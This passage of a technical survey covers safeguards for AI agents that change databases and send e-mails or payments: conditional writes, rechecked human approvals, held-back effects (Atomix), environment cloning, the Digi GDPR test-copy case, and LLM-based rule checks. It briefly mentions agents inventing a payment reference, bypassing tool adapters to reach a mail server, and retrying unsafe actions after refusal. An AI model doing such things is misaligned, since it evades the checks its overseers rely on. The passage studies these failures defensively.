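BEGIN;
SELECT 1 FROM refund_policy
WHERE id = 1 AND version = 4 FOR SHARE;
-- Continue only if this finds a row
UPDATE orders SET refunded = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 812 AND version = 12;
COMMIT;
```

The `FOR SHARE` lock stops anyone from changing the limit until the refund commits. If the limit is in another company's system, the shop needs another way to keep it fixed, such as a reservation that holds it for a minute. If the shop has none, Lyu, Ren and colleagues recommend blocking any action that can't be undone.

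Adding a condition to the final command doesn't always make it safe, even within one database. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a command that deletes a stored file's record only if nothing refers to it. The command kept records that already had references in the database, but in all 100 trials it missed a reference that another transaction was still adding. The deletions became safe when both transactions had to lock the file's row first.

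The same researchers measured how much the gap between the check and the write matters. They had up to 16 programs change records at random moments while agents prepared their actions. In one of the busiest settings, 66% of actions were unsafe without any check. A simple check just before the write, which left only a tiny gap, reduced that to at most 0.2%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking late, and the conditional write prevents the remaining unsafe actions. But the database was on the same machine, and a check that has to call a distant service leaves a much longer gap.

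### Five assumptions behind the safety guarantee

Lyu, Ren and colleagues argue that an action can't commit if one of its blocking conditions is false, as long as the final write covers the facts behind that condition. This depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail for the refund |
|---|---|
| ATR has a link from every fact that could affect the action | Nobody linked the limit to the refund, so ATR doesn't retest it |
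| Every test is correct | The test compares 80 pounds with a limit in dollars |
| Every relevant change gives the record a new version | An employee edits the order by hand and leaves the version at 12 |
| The final write uses the version that ATR tested | ATR tests version 12 but sends the number 13 |
| The database acts only if every version still matches | The database checks the order but not the limit |

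The guarantee doesn't cover the defect condition, because a failure of that condition leads to "replan" instead of "block". The guarantee also doesn't mean that the refund was a good idea, or that the bank will pay it only once.

The fourth assumption can fail if a language model supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models and asked the models which version each action was based on. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 44% of its proposals. If a model has read version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change has just raised the record to 18, the check wrongly passes. Across the three models, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. None did when the software used its own record of what the model had read.

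### What 210,000 runs can show

The main experiment used three scenarios: refunds, repairs to cloud servers, and purchasing. Each had five possible changes, two harmless and three that invalidated the action. Lyu, Ren and colleagues ran these 15 cases 210,000 times in total:

| Method | Invalid actions released | Valid actions replanned |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 126,000 of 126,000 | 0 of 84,000 |
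| Replan after any version change | 0 of 126,000 | 84,000 of 84,000 |
| ATR | 0 of 126,000 | 0 of 84,000 |

Every case included a version change, so the two simple methods could only have scored as they did. ATR's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no language model took part, developers wrote all the premises, and the rules ATR applied also defined the correct answers. The experiment shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that anyone can write a complete set of rules for a real agent.

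A fourth method retested every premise without using the index. It was as accurate as ATR but slower: with 4,093 recorded reads, it took 2.6 milliseconds and ATR took 9 microseconds. That difference is negligible for an agent that has been working for minutes. The index could matter more if each test requires a slow request to another system, but the timings didn't include such requests.

In a more informative test, the researchers randomly removed the only link between a critical fact and the action. When they removed 1%, 5% and 10% of these links, ATR let through 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions, and nothing else caught them. ATR can reduce this risk by linking an action to everything the agent read, but this requires more rechecking and doesn't help if nobody has recorded the premise.

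### When a cruder check is safer

Zheng and colleagues compared version checks with checks of written conditions on PostgreSQL, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or granting access. In the scripted tests, the version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes, while the condition check blocked none. Both blocked every unsafe action that the conditions covered.

They then tested both checks on five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three because those three happened to change the record the agent had read.

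A version check can therefore catch a problem that nobody thought of, which a condition check can't. ATR allows both, so it makes sense to use conditions for facts that developers understand well, such as a refund limit, and to replan after any change to the other records. But the more records the shop checks by version, the more often its agents will repeat work unnecessarily.

### REVISE and CoAgent

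*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. Suppose the shop's owner asks for a sales plan and then cuts the budget halfway through. REVISE records which fields each step reads, so it can stop or redo the steps that used the budget and keep the rest. Before a step's result becomes final, REVISE checks every revision made since the step began against everything the step read. New revisions wait during this check, so none can take effect between checking and acting. REVISE also holds back the step's outside actions until the check has passed.

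This requires no premises, because REVISE records the reads automatically. But it checks only whether a step used the changed field, not whether the change matters. It would ignore a new display name if the agent had never read the name, but it would make the agent redo its decision if the refund limit were cut from 100 to 90, even if the decision still held.

REVISE produced no outdated results in 15,939 runs, although 15,000 of these were load tests. In one set of applications, it needed 56% fewer model calls than starting over. The tests don't cover crashes or systems spread over several machines. REVISE also detects only changes sent to it as revisions, so it would miss a customer's order in the shop's live database unless somebody connected that database to REVISE.

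CoAgent, from a different team (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues), leaves the judgment to the agents. It puts them in a fixed order at the start. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. That agent then uses its model to decide whether the change matters, and repairs only the affected steps.

The order prevents endless repairs. Suppose one agent sets x to half of y, while another sets y to half of x. If each received the other's changes, every repair would trigger another. In CoAgent, only the agent later in the order adjusts, so the process ends. If agents write out of order, CoAgent undoes the writes and repeats them in the right order, so most tools need an undo command.

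In the Kubernetes example, the agent that had copied a faulty program version received a notice of the repair and fixed its new deployment with one command. The two agents finished in 33 seconds, compared with 50 seconds when they took turns and 64 seconds when one had to start over because of the conflict.

A model may detect a conflict that no developer anticipated, such as a second voucher for the same complaint. But it can misjudge a real conflict, as CoAgent's agents occasionally did. CoAgent guarantees that the outcome matches what the agents could have produced by running one at a time in some order, but only if they judge every notice correctly. The guarantee also covers only changes that agents make through CoAgent's tools, so the shop's customers and staff could still change data without any notice to the agents.

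The two approaches work well together if fixed conditions decide whether an action may go ahead and the model decides what to do after a refusal. Zheng and colleagues found that the wording of the refusal matters a great deal. Agents tried the unsafe action again 48% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown data from a replica, but 1.6% of the time when the message named the failed condition and its current value. The database still had to refuse those remaining attempts.

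### Human approvals that have gone out of date

A person's approval can go out of date, just as an agent's decision can. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 insurance claim, approved under a rule that requires senior review for claims of $5,000 or more. Before the payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when it was given, but it no longer justifies the payment.

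When an agent works on a copy, the reviewer usually approves a diff. Suppose the agent cuts the price of a lamp from $50 to $40. The manager approves this at 10:00 because the lamp costs the shop $35. At 11:00 the supplier raises its price to $45, which the shop records in a separate table of costs. A new diff made at noon would still show the lamp going from $50 to $40, because nobody has touched the row that the manager approved. If the change is applied, the shop will lose $5 on every lamp it sells.

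Conversely, if a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in the lamp's description at 11:00, the row gets a new version, but the manager's reason for approving the price still holds.

Existing tools mostly use version checks for approvals. HashiCorp's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform gives each record of its infrastructure a serial number and, before applying a saved plan, compares the plan's number with the latest one. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that GitHub can withdraw approval of a code change if the common starting version of the two branches changes after the review. A similar rule for the shop's products table would reject the lamp after the spelling correction but not after the supplier's price rise.

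Giving each approval an expiry time is not a reliable solution either. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) tested how often the right verdict on an action changed in five simulated systems. After eight steps, it had changed in 5% to 48% of cases, depending on the system. In two systems the rate was already near 48% after one step and hardly rose afterwards, so a shorter expiry time would have achieved little there. The verdicts came from fixed rules, not from people, but the same problem applies to the lamp. A one-day approval would last too long on the morning of a price rise and expire needlessly soon in most other weeks.

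A better approval record includes the exact change, the conditions behind it, and a note that the approval is valid only once. For the lamp, the condition is that the new price must be above the current cost. At promotion, the shop's software can retest this condition and compare the actual changes with the approved ones. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison inside an open transaction, just before the commit. It can catch extra rows that a trigger adds, which a reviewer wouldn't see in the agent's command. On twelve business tasks with deliberately introduced errors, it rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 36 correct runs.

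The approval can also change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that if a manager withdraws an approval, the order or product stays the same, so a version check on that record still passes. The paper found that LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used tools for building agents, run approved commands without reading the approval again. The final write should therefore check the approval's current status along with the other facts.

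Some approvals depend on a shared budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. A transfer of one credit is waiting for approval when another transfer uses the last credit. The software can prevent overspending by checking the budget again after the approval, or by reserving the credit before requesting approval. Reserving the credit keeps the approval usable, but it may hold up other transfers until the reviewer responds.

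Rechecking approvals creates more work for reviewers. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which later changes invalidated 15 approvals. Their system caught all 15, although one action had already gone ahead and needed correcting. But the number of actions it sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. One of the harmless cases needed a second approval only because the amount had changed within the same limit.

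Precise conditions would avoid some of these repeats, but reviewers rarely write down why they approved something. The manager might have accepted the lamp's price because it was above cost, because a competitor charges $42, or because the agent had been right the last twenty times. Software can retest the first reason and perhaps the second. If nobody recorded a reason, it is safest to show the manager what has changed since 10:00 and ask again.

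## Atomix: e-mails, payments and other effects a copy cannot contain

Suppose the example shop asks an agent to test a payment reminder on a branch with a full copy of the customers table. The agent's query should select only the 40 customers with unpaid orders, but the agent leaves out that condition, so its e-mail tool sends the reminder to all 8,000 customers. The team notices within minutes and discards the branch. The live database is unchanged, but customers have already received the e-mails.

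A database transaction wouldn't have helped. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, explains that file changes, Git operations and calls to outside tools can't take part in its database transactions. If an agent has already sent an e-mail, a rollback can delete the database's record of it but can't unsend the message.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and its tools. The layer lets the agent work through a task but holds back e-mails and similar actions until the whole task has succeeded.

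### Effects to hold back and effects to reverse

Atomix treats a tool call according to the kind of effect it has:

| Kind of effect | Example | During the task | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | writing a local file | stores the change for later | writes the file | discards the change |
| Reversible | reserving a hotel room | makes the reservation | keeps it | cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
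| Irreversible | sending an e-mail | holds the e-mail | sends it | discards it |

Reversible effects take place immediately. If an agent reserves a hotel room and Atomix cancels the reservation ten minutes later, the hotel has still seen it, and nobody else could book the room during those ten minutes.

Some effects can be neither held back nor reversed. Suppose the agent has to ask a customer which color of mug she wants. It can't continue without her answer, so it can't hold the question until the end, and it can't unsend the question afterward. The shop has to check such a message before it goes out, or accept the risk.

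### From a tool call to a released e-mail

Atomix handles each task, or each part of a task that has to succeed as a whole, as a transaction with a number. It works like this:

1. **Record:** A small piece of code for each tool, the adapter, notes which records a call reads or might change, and what kind of effect it has.
2. **Seal:** When all the calls have finished, the program that runs the agents seals the transaction. If a tool then tries to add another read or effect, Atomix cancels the transaction.
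3. **Wait:** Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still affect the same records.
4. **Check:** It cancels and retries the transaction if anything the agent read has changed, which serves the same purpose as ATR's final conditional write. The team can add its own test here.
5. **Settle:** Atomix releases the held effects and keeps the reversible ones. If it has cancelled the transaction, it discards the held effects and reverses the others, starting with the latest.

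The third step uses a marker for each record, called a frontier. A transaction with number e can settle only when

frontier(r) ≥ e for every record r that it read or might change.

A record's frontier reaches 7 when every transaction numbered below 7 that involves the record has finished. Suppose transaction 6 is cancelling order 812, while transaction 7 has read the same order and queued an e-mail saying the order will ship tomorrow. Atomix holds the e-mail until transaction 6 finishes. The cancellation changes the order, so Atomix discards the e-mail and retries transaction 7 with the new data. Transaction 8, which concerns order 900, doesn't have to wait for either.

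In a test with four agents, some tried to cancel an order while others tried to change its address. They had about five conflicts per run without coordination and none in 100 runs with Atomix. But this result depends on a program advancing the frontiers at the right time. When the researchers made it advance them too early, all 200 test transactions settled in the wrong order. Like CoAgent, Atomix doesn't detect changes made outside its tools, such as a customer's cancellation on the shop's website.

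### How many e-mails got out

In the main test of irreversible effects, Mohammadi and colleagues connected a workflow to a real mail and web endpoint and made the task fail in five ways, 100 times each. The causes were a tool failure, a timeout, an outdated read, a refusal by the final check, and the choice of a different branch. None of these 500 tasks should have sent its e-mail:

| Method | E-mails sent by the 500 failed tasks |
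|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix with e-mail labeled as the wrong kind | 300 |

All the methods delivered the e-mails from 500 successful tasks. Atomix sent no e-mails from failed tasks, which isn't surprising because it sends nothing until a task succeeds.

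Two older methods did as well as Atomix once the researchers had written code for the e-mail tool. The researchers argue that Atomix is easier to extend because each tool needs about 17 lines of code, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the method with locks and a log. But they also count 500 lines for Atomix itself and only 168 for the locking method. For their 20 tools, the total is 840 lines for Atomix and 768 for locking, and Atomix needs less code overall only with 26 or more tools.

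Holding effects back matters even more when an agent tries several solutions at once. In another test, 16 branches attempted the same task and the system kept one. Over 200 trials, methods that protected only the database let all 3,000 e-mails from the losing branches go out, while Atomix released none of them.

Atomix also helps agents recover from faulty tools, though not much more than the best alternative. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks from the agent benchmark τ-bench, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. It completed 17 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with checkpoints and replay, and at most two with any other method. The researchers chose a fault rate far higher than a shop would normally see in order to stress the systems.

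The hardest test combined competing agents, tool faults and confirmations that couldn't be undone. At the same fault rate, 65% of runs with Atomix were free of conflicts, outdated writes, wrongly sent confirmations and duplicates, compared with 17% of runs without protection. With three other methods, 62% or 63% of runs were free of these problems.

### When the label is wrong

Atomix relies on developers to describe every tool correctly. When researchers deliberately mislabeled effects, Atomix let through 17 of 200 irreversible ones. When adapters listed too few of the records a call involved, 66 conflicts occurred in 200 trials. Listing too many caused no errors, though it can make unrelated tasks wait for each other.

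Labeling tools correctly is hard because one call can set off others. Ang and colleagues give the example of a single web request that starts background jobs, writes files, calls outside services and changes the database. Suppose the shop's agent has a tool that sets an order's status to "shipped", and the shop's program e-mails the customer whenever an order ships. The developer should label this tool irreversible because the e-mail cannot be unsent. But the developer could miss this, since the tool itself only changes a status that the agent can set back to "packed".

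An agent that can run its own commands may also bypass the adapters and contact the mail server directly. The shop has to block that connection, just as it has to keep production passwords away from an agent working on a copy.

### A successful task can still send the wrong e-mails

Atomix would not have stopped the 8,000 payment reminders. The query ran, the e-mail tool worked and nobody else changed the records, so Atomix would have treated the task as successful and released every e-mail. In a test with 22 invalid actions, it let all 22 through until the researchers added a check of what the actions meant, which blocked them all.

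The shop could require that every recipient of a reminder has an unpaid order. Like any acceptance criterion, this test should come from the task description, not from the agent.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such checks. The system makes local changes in a private copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it examines the whole task, including which results the agent used to produce each message. In one example, an agent reads an error log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal on its own, but together they could reveal the key.

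Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its evaluation before they did harm, while versions of existing defenses stopped 14. These results don't show how Cordon would handle a risk that its rules don't cover. Its rollback also works only for local changes, so it can't undo a message that has passed the check and been sent.

### Keeping e-mails on the branch

The shop can get much of this protection from the database itself by using a transactional outbox, which Mohammadi and colleagues name as the closest method already in common use. The agent has no e-mail tool and instead adds each message as a row in an outbox table. A separate program reads the outbox in the live database, sends the waiting messages and marks them as sent.

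An e-mail written on a branch then stays there. The reviewer would see 8,000 new messages in the diff, and discarding the branch would discard them all. If the team merges the branch, the messages reach the live outbox with the changes they describe.

The method can go wrong if the team forgets that the copy includes the outbox. Suppose 30 messages are waiting when the team makes the branch at 10:00, and the live shop sends them a minute later. They are still waiting on the branch, so if somebody starts the mail program there for a test, 30 customers get the same e-mail twice. The same happens if the branch replaces the live database at noon, because the replacement removes the record that the shop has already sent the messages. A row merge keeps that record because only the live side has changed those 30 rows.

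### When the agent needs an answer

A payment is harder to postpone than an e-mail, because an agent can usually continue without knowing whether an e-mail has gone out. Suppose an agent charges a customer $40 for a replacement part and needs the payment reference to order the part from the supplier. If Atomix holds the payment, the agent gets a message that the call is "queued", but no reference. The agent can then stop, leave the reference blank or invent one.

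A simulated payment service could supply a reference, but the simulation may be wrong. If it accepts every card while the real service declines 3%, an agent that processes 200 payments will prepare 200 orders, and about 6 payments will fail when they are released. The shop then has to find everything the agent did on the assumption that those customers had paid.

Ang and colleagues suggest two ways to imitate an outside service. Replay returns recorded answers, which works if the agent repeats an earlier request and the true answer hasn't changed. A world model predicts what the service would do, so it can respond to new requests, but its predictions can be wrong. Either may be good enough for comparing plans. Before acting on the chosen plan, the agent should replace every simulated answer with a real one and check whether its later steps still make sense.

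Some services can also offer a temporary commitment. For example, many payment services can reserve money on a card and collect it later. The agent learns whether the card works, and the shop can cancel the reservation if the task fails. Try-confirm-cancel uses this idea, but it works only with services that support it.

The shop can also split the task by checking and settling the payment first, then letting the agent continue with the real reference. But the payment is already final if the supplier turns out to have no parts left.

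A similar problem arises at the end of a task with several irreversible effects, because Atomix releases them one at a time. If it pays a supplier and then can't send the order, it can't take back the payment. It retries the order a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no layer above the tools can solve this unless the services support a joint commit.

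### A refund is a new action

When an effect is already final, the usual remedy is compensation, a second action meant to make up for the first. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a systematic way to do this for long tasks. A saga is a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, in which each step has its own compensating transaction, C. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

- All the steps succeed: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
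- The saga stops after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse: T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For example, the shop charges a customer, reserves the last kettle for her and then fails to find a courier. It releases the kettle and refunds her. Because each step is a separate transaction, the shop doesn't have to lock its stock table while it looks for a courier.

Compensation reverses a saga's own change rather than restoring the old data. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, a flight has 50 reservations, a saga adds one, and two other people then book. To cancel, the saga has to subtract one from 53, as with the kettle count, rather than write back the original 50. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* also warns that the data may not return to its starting state.

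The world outside the database is even less likely to return to its earlier state. Say the agent wrongly charges a customer $80 on Monday and refunds her on Thursday. The two amounts cancel out, but if her rent payment failed on Tuesday, she may owe her bank a fee. Another customer may have seen that kettles were sold out and bought one elsewhere. Jim Gray, lead author on the two-tier replication paper, told Dr. Dobb's that actions such as drilling a hole in metal or firing a missile can't be undone, only "compensated".

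An apology has the same limitation. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with another that explains the problem. If the shop apologizes for its 8,000 reminders, most customers will probably forget about them. But some may already have paid a second time, and the apology doesn't return their money. The apology is also a mass e-mail, which the agent could send to the wrong people.

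Compensation can fail too. A refund may bounce because the customer has closed her account, and trying again won't help. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest providing an alternative procedure or having a person correct the problem. Microsoft recommends making each compensating step safe to repeat, since a retry might otherwise refund the customer twice.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes rolling back or compensating for a failed agent task "to ensure that no invalid side effects remain". That is a reasonable goal for database rows, but it can't be guaranteed for a letter or a payment. Atomix more realistically marks each effect of a cancelled task as clean, leaked or unresolved, or records that only some of the effects leaked. In 600 trials in which compensations often failed, it correctly identified the 557 that left no effects behind. Without this feature, the system reported 36 failures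 as clean in a similar test, so nobody would have known to fix them.

### Copying the agent's surroundings

A database branch also leaves out the agent's files, memory and running programs. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that loads data into a Python session, looks up the database's schema and tries out alternative schemas. If the system branches only the database, the Python session still holds the old schema. If it branches only the Python session, all the copies of the session change the same database, and their experiments interfere with one another.

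At the shop, an agent might load the product prices into a Python session and raise them by 10% on one branch. It then abandons the change and opens a new branch from the original snapshot. The new branch has the old prices, but the Python session still has the higher ones. If the agent uses the higher prices to calculate discounts, it carries part of the rejected experiment into the new branch.

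One solution is to copy the whole environment at the same moment. The Columbia researchers built Checkpoint-lite, which uses copy-on-write, and reported these preliminary timings:

| What the system saves | Checkpoint-lite | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 66 milliseconds, whatever their size | 11.21 seconds for 2 GB with containers |
| 1 GB of memory and files | 1.46 seconds | 8.84 seconds with Podman and CRIU |

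Podman is a tool for managing containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, and CRIU saves the state of running programs. Saving takes 1.46 seconds, so an agent could save its environment before every risky step without much delay. Branching the database takes additional time.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) goes further and copies a whole desktop, including open windows and browser sessions, for agents that use ordinary programs. It briefly pauses the desktop, rebuilds the desktop's programs in a new container and shares their memory by copy-on-write. Making sixteen copies took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 for CRIU. With GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, complete tasks ran up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU and up to 1.9 times as fast as with full virtual machines.

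But copying a desktop doesn't copy the services it is connected to. When TClone makes a copy, it closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't treat two copies as the same client. Each copy then has to reconnect. If the shop's database runs on another company's servers, all sixteen desktops could reconnect to the same database, so the shop also has to give each desktop its own database branch and address.

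A full copy may also contain saved passwords, browser logins and forgotten tokens like the one the agent found at PocketOS. TClone tries to limit the agent's access to these by recording which files and system functions a person needs for each program, then blocking the agent from most others. This can prevent an agent from reading an unrelated key, but not from misusing a login that its task requires.

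Huang and colleagues say that TClone doesn't commit, merge or roll back external effects such as e-mails and online payments. They suggest restricting the copy's network access, delaying outside actions or asking a person to approve them. The shop therefore has to make the same decisions about e-mails and payments whether it copies one table or an entire computer.

Most research on long-running agents offers no way to undo even the effects that can be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27, about 6%, expose any mechanism for rolling back decisions affected by it. None reports how often recovery succeeds after the information is corrupted, or what resources it requires. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but it searched specifically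 for work on rollback, so the true share may be even lower.

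## The Digi judgment: personal data in test copies

A copy can also do harm when nobody changes it or sends anything from it. In April 2018, after a server fault, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. Digi fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, told the company that he had reached the data through its public website. An agent's branch containing customer records carries the same risk, although this case did not involve AI.

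### A copy that nobody remembered

The hacker sent Digi one row of the test database as proof. *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (Court of Justice of the European Union, case C-77/21, 2022) puts the number of people affected at about 322,000. Most were customers in the test database. The rest were newsletter subscribers whose details were in a live database behind the same website.

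According to the decision by Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH, 2020), the copy contained customers' names, mothers' names, dates of birth, addresses, identity card numbers and bank account numbers, all unencrypted. The hacker got in through a flaw in the website's software that had been publicly known for more than nine years and had a free but unofficial fix. Digi regularly scanned its systems for such flaws but had left this website out. There is no evidence that anyone else read the data.

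Digi could not say for certain why the copy existed, because the logs from that time were gone. It inferred from a tester's old e-mail that the web servers had lost their connection to the database, and that somebody had loaded the copy to keep customer data available. Digi's rules required staff to find and delete data that no longer had a purpose, but staff missed this database. NAIH concluded that if Digi had deleted it on time, only the data of newsletter subscribers and website administrators would have been exposed.

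In May 2020 the authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, for breaking the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Digi appealed, and the court in Budapest asked the CJEU how to interpret two of the regulation's principles.

### Copying was allowed, keeping the copy was not

The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. The CJEU held that a company may still copy customer data into a test database if the testing is compatible with the original purpose. Digi had collected the data to provide subscriptions, and errors in its customer database could disrupt that service. Testing was therefore closely linked to that purpose, and customers could expect it. The CJEU left the final assessment to the Budapest court. Other relevant factors include how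 sensitive the data are and whether the company has safeguards such as encryption.

Storage limitation means that a company may keep data that identify people only as long as it needs the data. The CJEU held that this principle forbids keeping a test copy longer than the tests and corrections require. Digi said it had failed to delete the copy through an oversight, but the judges found this irrelevant.

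According to Halász's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court then threw out the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage limitation, and in June 2023 the authority set a new fine of 80 million forints (€205,000 according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Digi Telecommunications and Services Ltd*). The fine also covers the unfixed flaw and the missing encryption, so we can't tell how much of it was for the forgotten copy.

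By the same reasoning, a European shop could probably let an agent test a repair to its order records on a copy of them. If the agent used the copy to work out which customers would tolerate higher prices, the link to the purpose for which the shop collected the data would be much weaker. A copy-on-write branch is unlikely to be exempt from the GDPR just because it shares stored data with the original database. The regulation's definition of processing includes retrieving data, using them and making them available, and an agent on a branch does all of these.

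### More branches, more places to leak from

A branch, like the Replit agent's read-only access to live data, protects the live rows from changes but doesn't stop the agent from disclosing them. Ang and colleagues call the first kind of protection state safety and the second data safety. Branches also give a hacker more places to attack. Digi had one forgotten copy for a little over 500 days. If the shop's agents open 200 branches and leave each one for three days, the combined exposure is 600 days in less than a week. Branches with the same host tend to share its flaws, so the 200 risks are not independent. But each branch contains the data of all 8,000 customers, so a hacker who gets into any one of them can read all of it.

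Copies also make it harder to delete a customer's data. If she closes her account, her row disappears from the live database but remains in every earlier branch, snapshot and backup. The GDPR gives her the right to have her data erased once the shop no longer needs it, so the shop has to know which copies exist.

This conflicts with some of the precautions against damage to the live data. A team needs the starting snapshot for a merge, a backup with another company in case an agent deletes the first backup, and the replaced live database until the team has recovered the missing orders. These are good reasons to keep copies, but each eventually stops applying, and somebody has to notice when it does.

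### Masking can hide the fault

Masking replaces identifying details with invented ones before the agent sees them. The GDPR mentions a form of this, pseudonymisation, as a possible safeguard.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find customers who have registered twice. Customer 812 is Anna Kovács of 12 Mill Lane, and customer 4410 is Anna Kovacs of 12 Mill Ln. Anyone who saw both rows would suspect a duplicate. After masking, 812 is Rosa Bell of 4 Hill Road and 4410 is Tom Reed of 90 Station Street, so the agent reports that the table has no duplicates.

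Some tools always replace the same value with the same substitute, which preserves exact duplicates. This doesn't help here because "Kovács" and "Kovacs" are different values.

Masking can also create duplicates. If the tool picks at random from 500 names and 400 addresses, there are 200,000 possible combinations. The 8,000 customers form about 32 million pairs, so about 160 pairs of unrelated customers will get the same name and address.

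The shop could run a program on the real rows first and give likely duplicates a shared group number. The agent could then practice combining accounts on the masked copy. But the program would already have done the hard part, recognizing that different rows belong to the same person.

Digi made a similar objection to encryption, telling the authority that encrypting names, addresses and phone numbers would have interfered with the database's operation. It never explained how. GitLab was more specific about why it didn't mask its clones, citing the effect on query speed.

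Masked data may not be anonymous either. NAIH accepts that a company may keep anonymized data after the original purpose has ended, but only if nobody can work out who the data describes. If only one customer in a village ordered a wheelchair ramp, her neighbors could identify her from the order even if her name were masked.

### Getting changes off a masked copy

Suppose the shop makes a branch, masks the customers' names and addresses there, and has an agent correct the loyalty tiers of 200 customers. A three-way merge compares the branch with the original, unmasked snapshot, so it finds changes in all 8,000 rows. Hardly any of those rows have changed in the live database, so few conflicts stop the merge from replacing the real names and addresses with invented ones.

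The team can avoid this by taking a second snapshot right after masking. Comparing the finished branch with that snapshot gives only the 200 corrected tiers, which the team can apply to the live rows by customer number. This works only if the masking tool leaves the customer numbers unchanged, and only for columns that the tool didn't mask. If the agent adds a flat number to an invented address, the correction doesn't apply to any real address.

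Re-running the agent's commands is often simpler. "Move customer 4410's orders to customer 812" means the same thing in both databases. A command that searches by the name Rosa Bell is more dangerous, because in the live database it will match no one or, worse, a real customer called Rosa Bell.

### Synthetic rows and smaller copies

Synthetic rows are invented, so leaking them normally harms nobody. But a generator trained on the live data can reproduce an unusual customer's record almost exactly.

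The main drawback is that synthetic rows contain only the faults that their author or generator put there. If nobody thought about accents, the test data won't include both a Kovács and a Kovacs. The agent's corrections to synthetic rows are also useless to the live database, because those customers don't exist there, so the shop can keep only the script or schema change.

A partial copy contains only the real data the task needs. This is the best choice for correcting the 300 wrong prices, because the agent needs the products table and no customer data. It also follows the GDPR's principle of data minimization, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

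Partial copies work less well when the agent needs to compare customers with each other. If the shop copies a random 10% of its customers, the chance that the sample includes both records in a duplicate pair is 10% of 10%, or 1%. With 40 duplicate pairs in the live table, about two samples in three would contain no complete pair.

A partial copy is also slower to make than a copy-on-write branch. A branch normally includes the whole database, so the shop has to write out the partial copy separately. It could instead make an ordinary branch and deny the agent's account access to the customers table, but a hacker who got into the branch by another route could still find the table there.

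### When a copy should expire

Automatic expiry would have deleted Digi's copy even though everybody had forgotten it. It doesn't interfere with testing, so it is the easiest of these measures to adopt. But it can also delete work that nobody has reviewed yet, or a snapshot that the team still needs for a merge.

The CJEU's rule lets the company keep the copy only as long as it needs it, so a fixed period may not comply. If every branch lasts 30 days and the agent finishes on the first day, the shop keeps customer data for 29 days without a reason. It should delete the branch as soon as the team has promoted or rejected the work, and use the expiry date only in case somebody forgets.

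Each branch should also have a record of its task and its owner. Digi had no such record and was still disputing the purpose of its copy with the authority when the case reached the CJEU. Deleting a branch doesn't delete data the agent has copied from it, such as a customer spreadsheet in its working folder.

### Asking a language model to enforce a data rule

An agent can still disclose data that its task requires it to read, even if the copy is small and short-lived. DAPLab notes that access controls limit who can access data and constraints limit what a database stores, but neither governs how an agent uses the data between access and storage.

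One possible check is to ask a second model whether each query breaks a rule. Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, tested this on 13 queries from TPC-H, a standard set of business questions for databases. The rules were simple, for example that the average quantity must not exceed 30. The models saw each query and the first 100 rows of its result. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 score of only 0.4, according to Ang and colleagues. The score combines precision, the share of warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of violations that the model catches:

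F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if ten queries break a rule and the model flags ten queries, four of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. The model has missed six violations and blocked six harmless queries.

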